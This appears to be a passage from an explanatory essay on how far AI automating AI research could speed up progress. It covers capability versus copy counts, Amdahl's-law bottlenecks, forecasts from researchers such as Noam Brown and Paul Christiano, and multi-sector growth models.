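Each generation of AI is also more capable, which the number of copies doesn't capture. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would achieve little. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that vast numbers of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, a more capable AI adds more to research effort than the standard model allows. No one knows how much more, because there is no reliable way to convert a gain in capability into an equivalent number of extra copies.

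More capable AI researchers could also ease the serial bottleneck, which extra copies can't do. In the example of three rounds of weekly experiments, a researcher who picks the right experiment first needs one week instead of three. Trammell lists better "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, among the ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both efficiency and capability in a growth model. Better technology increases the research that each unit of compute can do (efficiency) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do (capability). With a capability exponent of 1, doubling the level of technology would halve that share, say from 10% to 5%. If the share of tasks equals the share of time, Amdahl's law then raises the maximum speed-up from 10 to 20 times. The model assumes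 that the human share never reaches zero.

### How fast do insiders expect it to go?

Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't expect a 100-fold speed-up of AI research any time soon but hasn't ruled out a threefold one, according to Understanding AI. At a λ of 0.6, a threefold speed-up takes about six times the effort and a 100-fold one about 2,200 times. If Chan and colleagues are right about the potential workforce, OpenAI could supply enough agents for either, so a shortage of agents wouldn't explain his doubt. Waiting could explain it, because if a third of the research cycle consists of experiments and other steps that nobody can shorten, the speed-up can't exceed threefold.

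Some of that gain may already have happened. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic thinks it could be progressing twice as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but cautions that the analysis uses Anthropic's own index and unpublished data. If both figures are right and refer to the same period, AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. The figures don't show how much of that speedup came from more agents and how much from better ones.

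Acceleration can also come from research outside software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that help one another, with higher economic output paying for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. The wider feedback loop may therefore continue even if diminishing returns would stop acceleration from software research alone, though six years is much slower than the software-only forecasts.

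Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects a quicker change. In the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, where he spoke only for himself, he said systems far more capable than today's were possible within six to 12 months. According to the host's summary, capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has mathematics, and this could soon mean billions of agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything.

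Noahpinion reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same comparison with mathematics and thinks AI research also has many easy discoveries left for a system that is persistent enough. The comparison fits some parts of AI research better than others. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem needed little more than their own reasoning and one another's messages, so 10,000 of them could finish in 88 hours. Agents that improve code or theory could work much the same way. But when an idea can be judged only by a full-size training run, they have to wait for the run to finish.
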